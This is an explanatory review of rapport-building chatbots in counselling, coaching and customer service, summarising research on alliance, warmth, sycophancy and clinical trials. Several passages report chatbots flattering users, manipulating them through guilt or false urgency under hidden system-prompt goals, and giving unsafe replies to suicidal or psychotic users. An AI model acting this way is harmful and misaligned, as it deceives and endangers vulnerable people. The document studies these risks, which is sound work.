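# Rapport-building chatbots in coaching, counselling and customer service: benefits and pitfalls

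## What rapport-building chatbots are and how they are made

A rapport-building chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech, in wording that makes people feel it is paying attention to them and wishes them well. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Most such chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Coaching services use them to help people reach goals, counselling services use them to ease distress, and companies use them to answer customers and staff. Some chatbots are built for one of these services, but many people use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for the same purposes.

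A chatbot's manner can be much the same in every setting while the interests it serves differ. Suppose an office worker types, an hour after a quarrel with her manager, that she wants to quit today. A coaching bot might ask what she wants her working life to look like in a year and whether resigning this afternoon brings that closer, because its job is to serve goals that she sets. A counselling bot would probably leave the decision alone for a while and ask about the quarrel and how she has been sleeping, because it serves her health, which may require putting off her plan. The staff-service bot on her employer's website could open with the same sympathetic sentence and then steer her towards an internal transfer, because the employer pays for the bot and replacing her costs money.

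The last case is a conflict of interest, because the party that controls the adviser gains from a choice that may be worse for the person advised. The same conflict can arise with coaching bots, which an employer may pay for, and with any bot whose company earns from use and so gains when conversations run longer. Margot van der Goot, a communication scientist, says in a profile by the University of Amsterdam that OpenAI benefits when people use ChatGPT as much as possible, and that a chatbot that feels like a warm friend helps with this. This is an expert's interpretation of the incentive, not a measurement of its effect.

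### Rapport, working alliance and warmth

The usual account of rapport comes from a psychology paper about people, *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and care) and coordination (the feeling of being in step). Each can occur without the others. Teenagers trading insults pay close attention to each other without being friendly, and pedestrians at a busy crossing coordinate while ignoring one another. The importance of each component also changes over time. Positivity matters a lot at a first meeting, because strangers expect friendliness but forgive some awkwardness. People who know each other judge rapport more by how smoothly the exchange runs. User ratings of a chatbot after a single session therefore probably reflect its friendliness more than anything else.

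Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also allowed that someone who feigns interest and warmth can still make the other person feel rapport. A chatbot can therefore produce that feeling whether or not it has feelings itself.

Researchers measure rapport by asking people about it or by watching for its signs. Lim (2025) did both in *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)*. Thirty people each had six short sessions with a health coach that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten met an animated coach in virtual reality that smiled and kept eye contact, ten met the same coach with a lowered gaze and a blank face, and ten typed to a text version. Participants rated statements such as "We had good rapport" from 1 to 7, and the headsets recorded where the virtual-reality users looked. In the first two sessions, 77% of recorded glances in the smiling-coach group went to the coach, compared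 with 29% in the blank-faced group. The rapport ratings did not differ reliably between these groups, though they were higher for the blank-faced coach (5.6 against 5.07). Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, but the results show that more attention to a coach need not come with higher reported rapport.

Counsellors and coaches care more about a related idea, the working alliance. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, gave it three features: the helper and the person seeking change agree on goals, they agree on the tasks each will do, and they develop a bond. Bordin proposed that the strength of this alliance matters more to the outcome than the school of therapy, but admitted that direct evidence was still scarce. He expected the idea to apply to teachers and students too. The worker who wants to quit may feel a bond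 with her employer's bot, but if the employer configured it to keep her, she and the bot do not agree on goals and so have no alliance in Bordin's sense.

The standard measure is a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short form has twelve statements, four for each feature. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of Filipino clients and their therapists, gives one example about goals, that the client and the therapist "collaborate on setting goals for my therapy", and one about the bond, "I feel that ___ appreciates me". The form is easy to adapt to a chatbot. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a counselling chatbot named Clare, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) replaced "therapist" with "Clare". But the answers may not mean the same thing when they are about a machine. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of public attitudes to AI mental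 health support, reports that chatbots sometimes score about as high as therapists do face to face, and also warns that users may be projecting qualities onto the system.

Warmth is a narrower concept because it is a property of the wording. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They scored it with a program that checks whether a text resembles how people address friends and mentors or how they address strangers and examiners. Human raters then confirmed that the higher-scoring models came across as warmer.

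### Persuasion, manipulation and flattery

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's judgement. Suppose the employer's bot tells the worker that her contract pays the annual bonus in March and that she forfeits it if she resigns in February, then shows her the clause. This is fair persuasion, because she can check the claim and weigh it. If the bot instead tells her how sad it would be to see her let the team down, and adds that the transfer offer expires tonight when no deadline exists, it is manipulating her through guilt and false urgency.

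Many forms of influence between these are disputed, including charm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics that could reasonably be called manipulative, and the first is charming someone into wanting to please you. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits deception well but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target is almost sure to notice. A speaker can also be unfair while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to mention. For example, the employer's bot could list every real reason to stay and none to leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

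The dispute affects how experiments measure harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A worker whom the bot tricks into staying in a job has suffered process harm even if the job turns out well. The researchers estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, and use changes in people's beliefs and choices as a stand-in for outcome harm. They call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because it can't distinguish changes caused by fair arguments from those caused by unfair ones.

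Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. In the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London, and a sycophantic model agrees. Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct or self-image rather than a factual claim. For example, a bot might hear only a worker's side of a quarrel and assure her that she was entirely in the right.

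Sycophantic replies are pleasant to receive, which is one reason to distinguish between how much people like a chatbot and how useful it is. The same distinction applies to human therapy. *From Alliance to Nexus*, an article on digital therapeutic relationships, points out that a good alliance is not always harmonious, because therapists sometimes have to challenge a client, which may strain the relationship for a time. Researchers can learn from a user's high rating how the conversation felt, but they need to measure separately whether the user slept better, kept to a savings plan or made a sound decision about a job.

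### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described the first well-known chatbot in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). It ran on a shared computer that people reached by typewriter. The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock frame. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matched a pattern of any words, "you", any words, "me". The program kept the words between "you" and "me", swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It did not need to know what the words meant. If it found no keyword, it could use a stock remark such as "Please go on", or return to something the user had typed earlier that contained the word "my".

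Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The speaker supplies the understanding but credits the partner with insight and background knowledge. Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, because people who feel understood may also trust the machine's judgement.

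ELIZA was not designed to build lasting relationships with its users. By the early 2000s, short experiments had shown that people like a computer more when it flatters them or jokes, but nobody had checked whether the effect lasted with repeated use. Bickmore and Picard tested this in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005). They defined "relational agents" as programs designed to build long-term social and emotional relationships with their users, and built one called Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Laura's thirty daily conversations were scripted, and users chose their replies from menus. A database let her refer to earlier conversations, so she might mention days later that a user liked exercising with a friend.

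Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to one of three groups for a month. Everyone logged their exercise and had access to educational pages. Two groups also talked every day to a chatbot called Laura. One group's version used small talk, empathy, humour and references to past conversations, and the other's left these out. People who used the sociable version liked Laura more, rating her 5.21 on a seven-point scale, against 4.61 in the other group. At the last session, 69% of them chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% of those who used the businesslike version. Three people pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. On the alliance questionnaire, the sociable version's users reported a stronger bond but no better agreement on goals and tasks. They exercised no more than the other two groups.

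Many participants were already fairly active, which left little room for improvement, so Bickmore and Picard looked again at the 45 or so least active. In the final week, those who had talked to either version of Laura met the thirty-minute exercise goal on more days than those who had not (5.66 against 3.36). The subgroup was small and they chose it after the study had begun, but the results suggest that the daily conversation about exercise helped and that the friendliness added little.

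The therapy and customer-service bots of the following years mostly followed scripts and took menu choices or simple phrases as input. As Bickmore and Picard had noted, limiting what users can enter lets designers write a fitting answer to everything. With a language model, users can type anything and receive a fluent reply that refers to the details of their message, but no author has read the reply before they see it. Some services combine the two methods. Schäfer and colleagues describe one called Clare, in which a language model conducts the conversation, rules written by clinical psychologists select the exercise, and a separate safety system looks for signs of suicide risk and directs the user to human help.

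### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers shape a language model's manner in several stages. After training it on general text, they fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples of the desired behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues needed only 1,617 real conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, to make five models warmer. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply with more empathy, informal phrasing and validation, without changing the content, and then trained the models on the rewritten replies. Two passes through this material produced most of the gain in warmth. Clare's makers used the same general method with invented conversations that psychologists and psychotherapists had reviewed.

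In preference training, people compare answers and mark the ones they like better. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The method rewards clear and courteous replies, but it can also reward flattery when raters prefer agreement to correction.

Most companies that offer a chatbot rent a finished model instead of doing either kind of training themselves. They then write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Lim's health coach got its manner from a prompt based on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons to change. A prompt can also set a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of moving people towards one side of a question. In one condition,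 the prompt also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it left these out and forbade deception. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model. Across these experiments, which had 10,101 participants in total, the researchers found that the model would manipulate when prompted to. One model with three different system prompts could therefore produce all three advisers to the worker who wants to quit.

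Prompts control a model's behaviour less strongly than training does. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to make models warmer instead of fine-tuning them, the side effects on accuracy were smaller and varied more between models.

Chatbots usually remember earlier chats through software outside the model, which saves notes or past messages and adds the relevant ones to the next conversation. Laura's database worked in much the same way, and Clare stores selected details if the user consents. This supplies some of the coordination that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expected of older relationships, because the user doesn't have to explain herself again each time. It also gives the operator a record of what worries her, which a counsellor can use to help her but a seller can use to work out how to pressure her.

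### The vocabulary of trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use the chatbot or join a comparison group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Researchers can't draw that conclusion without a comparison group. Schäfer and colleagues found that stress scores among Clare's users fell by about one point on a twenty-point scale in four weeks, but said they could not attribute the drop to Clare. People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and often improve anyway. Also, only 53 of the 348 active users remained in the four-week sample, and those who left may have fared differently.

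Many mental-health trials use a waiting-list control, in which the comparison group gets the service after the study ends. This design accounts for improvement that comes with time, but not for improvement that may come from attention or the expectation of help. A chatbot that outperforms a waiting list may therefore be no more effective than a self-help book or a friendly phone call.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that their warmer models' error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 60.3% relative to the original rates. These figures express the increase in different ways. For example, an error rate that rises from 10% to 16% has risen by 6 percentage points, or by 60% of its starting value.

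A standardised effect size makes results on different scales comparable. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Bickmore and Picard's trial, people with the sociable Laura liked her 0.60 points more on average than people with the businesslike one did, and the standard deviation was about 1.33, which gives an effect size of 0.45. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of the people with the sociable Laura liked her more than the average person liked the businesslike one. Near the end of the month, people with the sociable version averaged 38.9 minutes of exercise a day and people with the businesslike version averaged 41.1. With a standard deviation of nearly 19, the effect size is about −0.12, a negligible difference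 in favour of the businesslike version.

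## Trials of counselling chatbots

People who have a good working alliance with their therapist tend to benefit more from therapy. In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018), Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. This means that alliance is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance also have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of patients with a below-average alliance.

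A chatbot that formed this kind of alliance might therefore help some of the many people who can't get a therapist. Trials give fair evidence that people who use a counselling chatbot for a few weeks end up somewhat less depressed than people who receive nothing. There is much weaker evidence that rapport causes the difference.

### Therabot

A laboratory at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot, a phone app, in 2019. Its language model was trained on example dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Heinz and colleagues reported the first clinical trial of such a system in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to the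 app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks and then stayed available without prompts for another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Worries about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group. These percentages measure change from users' own starting points, so the comparison with the waiting list is more informative. Users in all three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, according to a summary by C4TBH, Dartmouth's centre for technology and behavioural health.

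Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average. They rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is similar to what patients report about human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial received cognitive therapy, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients. The C4TBH summary recommends that future trials include an active comparison and a similar amount of in-person therapy.

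The trial also had safeguards that most people who talk to a chatbot do not have. The app displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected talk of suicide, and the research team reviewed conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies, such as when it gave medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so bad replies were rare per message. But there were 28 interventions among 106 people, or about one for every four users, although some people may have needed several. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team that was ready to act. Heinz likewise said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

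### Comparisons with group therapy and ChatGPT

Two trials published in 2026 compared chatbots with more than a waiting list or no treatment. In the larger one, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks with a chatbot called Kai, twelve weekly sessions of group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, JAMA Network Open). Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from several schools of therapy and checks in with users every morning and evening.

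After twelve weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the students in group therapy, and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, they scored 1.99 points lower than the waiting-list students. Trauma symptoms did not differ between the groups. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) adds that three months later Kai's users still scored 1.65 points lower on anxiety than the group therapy students. There were no serious adverse events, and distress rose briefly in 4 of the 336 Kai users and 5 of the 331 group therapy students.

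Kai's advantage over human therapists looks less impressive when the average scores are compared. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), reports these averages for 977 students who seem to come from the same trial. Anxiety among Kai's users fell by less than one point, from 7.22 to 6.31. It rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in the therapy groups and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other students getting worse. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the study took place during a long period of national stress. Kai may have protected students from some of that stress, which would be a real benefit but a different one from recovery.

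The group therapy was also a weak comparison, since it reduced anxiety no more than no treatment did. Each group had about twenty members and met for ninety minutes a week, which left four or five minutes per student. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with the waiting list, and Kai's 0.65-point advantage over it on that measure was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

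Among students who started above the usual cut-off for anxiety, 56.5% of Kai's users finished below it, against 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. The equivalent figure for trauma symptoms, 58.3% of Kai's users, would be misleading without a comparison group, because 54.3% of students on the waiting list also dropped below the cut-off.

All of these scores come from questionnaires that students filled in knowing which treatment they'd had, and more than a third of the students did not answer the three-month follow-up. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot, although a research assistant with no ties to the company handled the randomisation. Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, which is worrying unless they no longer need it.

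A smaller trial tested whether a chatbot has to be designed for therapy to help users. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues spent three weeks following 147 volunteers who were not seeking treatment. They asked 44 to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy. Users describe their problem and what they hope for, and the app helps them find a small next step. Another 60 were asked to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them with ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

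Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with questionnaires alone. The effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.44, close to medium by the usual rule of thumb, but both differences were smaller than the 3.3 points or so that researchers treat as the smallest meaningful change on this scale. Neither chatbot had a reliable effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Kuta and colleagues recorded no adverse events.

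The trial does not show that the two chatbots work equally well. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind to 0.39 for ChatGPT, so either chatbot could be much better than the other and a trial of this size might not detect it. More than a third of the volunteers did not complete the final survey. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and followed a more rigid format. The volunteers were also keen on AI therapy from the start and knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement in both chatbot groups may reflect their expectations.

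### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, support a modest effect on depression. The newest, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), covers ten trials with 1,301 participants. It reports an effect of 0.40 on depression, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.62, and almost no effect on anxiety (0.03). The anxiety result is at odds with the trial in Israel, where anxiety showed the clearest difference.

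Yuan and colleagues' estimate applies mostly to an older kind of chatbot than the ones people use now, which may be part of the explanation. Eight of the ten chatbots picked their replies from a prepared stock, and two generated them. Yuan and colleagues searched again in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria, which exclude pilot studies and require CBT at the core of the treatment.

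*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven trials with 2,220 participants and found a similar average effect on depression, 0.46. But results varied so much between trials that the confidence interval includes zero. The estimated range for the true effect in a new setting runs from a very large benefit (1.50) to moderate harm (−0.58), so the average is a poor guide to any particular app.

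### Is rapport the reason?

Shoshani and colleagues tried to find out how Kai helped by having users rate the chatbot on fifteen statements about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from a scale for rating counsellors. They call the result an alliance, but it is closer to perceived warmth because it omits agreement on goals and tasks. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates, in standard deviations, how strongly each measure is associated with the next.

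Students who rated their alliance with Kai more highly used it more, with a coefficient of 0.31. The published abstract also gives a coefficient of −0.58 between alliance and symptoms, meaning that students with higher ratings had fewer symptoms. ReachMD instead reports −0.58 between use and symptoms, and −0.18 for the indirect association between alliance and symptoms through use. ReachMD's version seems more likely, since 0.31 multiplied by −0.58 is −0.18. If so, students who rated Kai one standard deviation higher had symptoms about a fifth of a standard deviation lower through greater use, a much weaker link than the abstract suggests.

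Neither version shows that rapport caused anything. The researchers randomised which students used Kai, but not how warm students found it. Students whose anxiety is easing for another reason may like the app more and keep using it, and motivated students may rate it highly, write to it often and also do the breathing exercises. In the companion paper, the loneliest students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely (2,490 words a week against 1,217), and anxiety fell more among lonelier users. Shoshani and colleagues did not plan the analysis of use as the explanation until after the trial, and they advise caution about it. The same ambiguity affects *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey that found a correlation of 0.26 between users' alliance scores and how often they used a chatbot.

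Huang and colleagues looked at the design of the chatbots. Two reviewers scored each one for emotional responsiveness, meaning how well it adapts its empathy to the user. More people completed the programme in trials of the more responsive chatbots, but the link between responsiveness and symptoms was much less consistent. Rapport may therefore keep people using a chatbot without itself reducing their symptoms. *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety* raises a similar possibility, that structure, repetition and easy access produce the improvement.

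The alliance scores are also a problem because they are much the same for very different chatbots. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,205 users of a counselling app within five days of installation. The average score was 3.64, slightly above Therabot's, although most users had barely begun using the app. Either people form a working alliance with a chatbot almost at once, or the questionnaire mostly measures a pleasant first impression.

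Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2025, Schäfer and colleagues surveyed people who had signed themselves up for Clare, the counselling chatbot described earlier, about their motives, expectations and alliance with the chatbot. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such systems, the participants were English-speaking adults with anxiety, depression or loneliness, and they had to keep using Clare between measurements to stay eligible. The answers therefore come from people who kept using Clare and, like the uncontrolled data from the app Ash, cannot show that the service helped.

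Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to an experiment on rapport. In October 2023 they randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, for two weeks. Both versions offered the same exercises, such as challenging a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for, but one wrote its replies with a language model and the other used prewritten text. When the chatbot summarised a user's problem, users confirmed it had understood them 98% of the time with the language model and 69% with the script. Despite this difference, the average bond score after two weeks was 3.9 in both groups, and users were about equally satisfied.

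This suggests that being understood more accurately does not necessarily strengthen the bond. But the trial, which Woebot Health's own employees ran, was too small to rule out a modest difference and did not measure symptoms. Another experiment, *Anna vs. Judith*, instead varied the therapy, giving people with social anxiety either psychodynamic therapy or CBT from an AI. Alliance scores were again almost the same, at 25.1 and 24.2 in the fourth week.

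To find out whether rapport itself improves symptoms, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warm or a plain chatbot that delivers the same therapy. Psychologists could write one course of therapeutic exercises and word each reply in two ways, one affectionate and one civil but plain, with the same questions and advice in both. Bickmore and Picard ran a similar comparison for physical exercise with Laura, and users formed a stronger bond with the sociable version but did not exercise more. None of the counselling trials above has made this comparison for depression or anxiety.

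Such a trial would need an alliance questionnaire, to confirm that the warm version created more rapport, and interviewers who assess symptoms without knowing which version a person had. If warmth adds a small effect of 0.2, each version would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the Therabot, Kuta and Woebot trials had in any group. If the warm version reduced symptoms more, it might have done so only by making people use the chatbot more. Researchers could test this by also randomising whether people have a fixed number of sessions or use the chatbot freely. If warmth helped only the people with free use, it would be working by bringing them back to the exercises.

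### Stigma and unsafe replies

Trials measure average outcomes among people who agreed to take part, so they can easily miss a rare reply that does serious damage. Auditors look for such replies directly by sending a chatbot difficult messages and judging its responses. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. The researchers also sent messages that a therapist would recognise as signs of danger. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and a chatbot offered sympathy and then facts about a bridge.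 Other replies went along with delusions. Larger and newer models did not reliably do better.

A common defence of counselling chatbots is that they are purpose-built, unlike general assistants. Heinz and colleagues draw a similar contrast with companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes them as writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The systems in the trials do have unusual protections. Woebot's software checked everything users typed before it reached the language model, and checked each answer before showing it. When the company's staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies after the trial, they found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis or broke their other rules. In the worst reply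 they reported, the chatbot told a user who had said only that they were hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

The argument holds for these particular systems, but not for every chatbot marketed as a therapist. Moore and colleagues tested some that companies offered to the public as therapists, and these gave unsafe replies too. Checking and staff protected people in the trials, and a chatbot can be labelled a therapist without having either. The argument also doesn't cover people who use a general assistant for counselling. Kuta and colleagues' volunteers felt about as much better after talking to ChatGPT as after using a therapy app, so they would have had little reason to switch to the app.

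Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes a 2026 audit in JAMA Psychiatry in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages that suggested psychosis. According to a JAMA Network news release, GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people were using, but people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so presumably less likely to pay for the better model. OpenAI has since released newer models, and this result may not apply to them.

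Some failures appear only as a conversation continues. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a study with thirty simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking help with a risky action. Over conversations of up to ten turns, the chatbots' replies became riskier, most sharply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Risk also peaked when users wanted to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Single-message tests would miss this pattern, which limits the otherwise broad audit in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) of how chatbots judged the urgency of 112 written cases.

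Chatbots designed for closeness do not seem to be safer in a crisis. In a comparison of replies to adolescents in crisis, reported in HealthDay's *Companion Chatbots Have Fewer Safeguards for Teens Than General Assistant Chatbots*, reviewers judged 83% of the general assistants' replies appropriate, but only 22% of the companion chatbots'. The general assistants also directed teenagers to specific help more often (73% against 11%) and had more replies rated empathetic (93% against 42%). The comparison doesn't show that a friendly manner causes bad crisis care, because the products differ in many other ways, including how much their makers have invested in safety.

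The findings of the audits and the trials are compatible because they mostly concern different people. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were psychotic or acutely suicidal, and Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year, whereas auditors pose as people like these. Audits show that a chatbot can fail when it receives a certain message, but they don't measure how often real users send such a message or what happens to those users afterwards.

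Screening participants does not remove all safety risks. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues paid 125 adults with at least mild symptoms to use a new chatbot for two weeks in late 2025. The study excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or with a serious mental illness. Ten participants still set off a safety alert: five over possible harm to themselves, two over harm to others and three over harm from someone else. Clinicians reviewed each flagged conversation within two hours to decide whether to phone the person.

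## Trials of AI coaching and personal advice

Coaching starts from a goal that a healthy client chooses, whereas counselling usually starts from distress. Researchers judge coaching by goal attainment, which is how close the client gets to that goal. Barger (2025) explains in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* that a coach does not need to be an expert in the client's field, because the coach's job is to help clients find their own solutions.

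The trials so far suggest that a language model can help people make progress on a goal, but they don't show that it works better than a written exercise or as well as a human coach. People readily act on personal advice from a general-purpose chatbot, though it is much less clear that they end up better off.

### What a coaching bot does

Many coaching bots draw on two findings from psychology. People achieve more when their goals are specific and challenging but achievable, and they are more likely to act when they have linked the action to a specific cue. A bot might help someone turn "get fitter" into "run five kilometres without stopping by June", and then make a plan such as "if it is Tuesday and I have just got home, I put on my running shoes".

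*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) describes Leon, a typical coaching bot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In a four-phase career coaching session, Leon asks about the user's working life, the activities that give her energy and her priorities, then helps her write three goals for the coming month. Sessions averaged 22 minutes and 49 messages. Other bots stay involved after the goal is set. The student coach in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) asks questions such as "Is there a part of your goal that feels unrealistic?" Beebo, a fitness coach described in Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset*, puts workouts in the user's calendar if she agrees.

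Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which chatbot features help people set goals. They randomly assigned 543 people to five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions, and another guided users through the process step by step from a script. The other three added suggestions from a language model, feedback on what the user had written, or both. Guidance and feedback led people to write better goals and plans, while suggestions made no difference to the main outcomes. None of the three features made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act on their plans.

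### Comparisons with human coaches

The best-known comparison of AI and human coaching predates language-model coaches. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) describes Vici, a scripted chatbot on the messaging app Telegram that helped users set realistic goals and choose actions, and later asked about progress and obstacles. The researchers compared two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, half of the 210 students had six monthly sessions with a professional coach. In the second, which began in 2019, half of the 268 students had access to Vici. All the students rated how far they had achieved two goals and how hard the goals were, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings.

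The average score rose from 27.7 to 41.2 with human coaches and from 26.1 to 41.1 with Vici. The two control groups finished at 37.7 and 35.0. Terblanche and colleagues concluded that Vici was as effective as the human coaches. They suggested that Vici made up for its lack of human intelligence by following goal-setting theory rigorously, including by asking about progress every time.

But the comparison between human coaching and Vici was not randomised. The second trial also overlapped with the first Covid lockdown. Human coaching stopped three months before the last survey, while students could keep using Vici. The analysis includes only students who answered all eight surveys. This excluded 44% of the Vici group but only 10% of the human-coached group, so the remaining Vici users may have been unusually determined.

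Two of the same researchers later got a different result in a direct comparison. In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 senior leaders at an international education company to a human coach, a chatbot enhanced with generative AI, or a waiting list. They had expected the chatbot to help people reach their goals, if not to improve their well-being, but only human coaching worked, with medium to large effects.

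With about 38 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot. Leaders with a human coach also had an hour-long appointment every week, whereas the researchers only asked the others to spend an hour a week with the chatbot. That difference probably matters, because a session is easier to skip when nobody is waiting.

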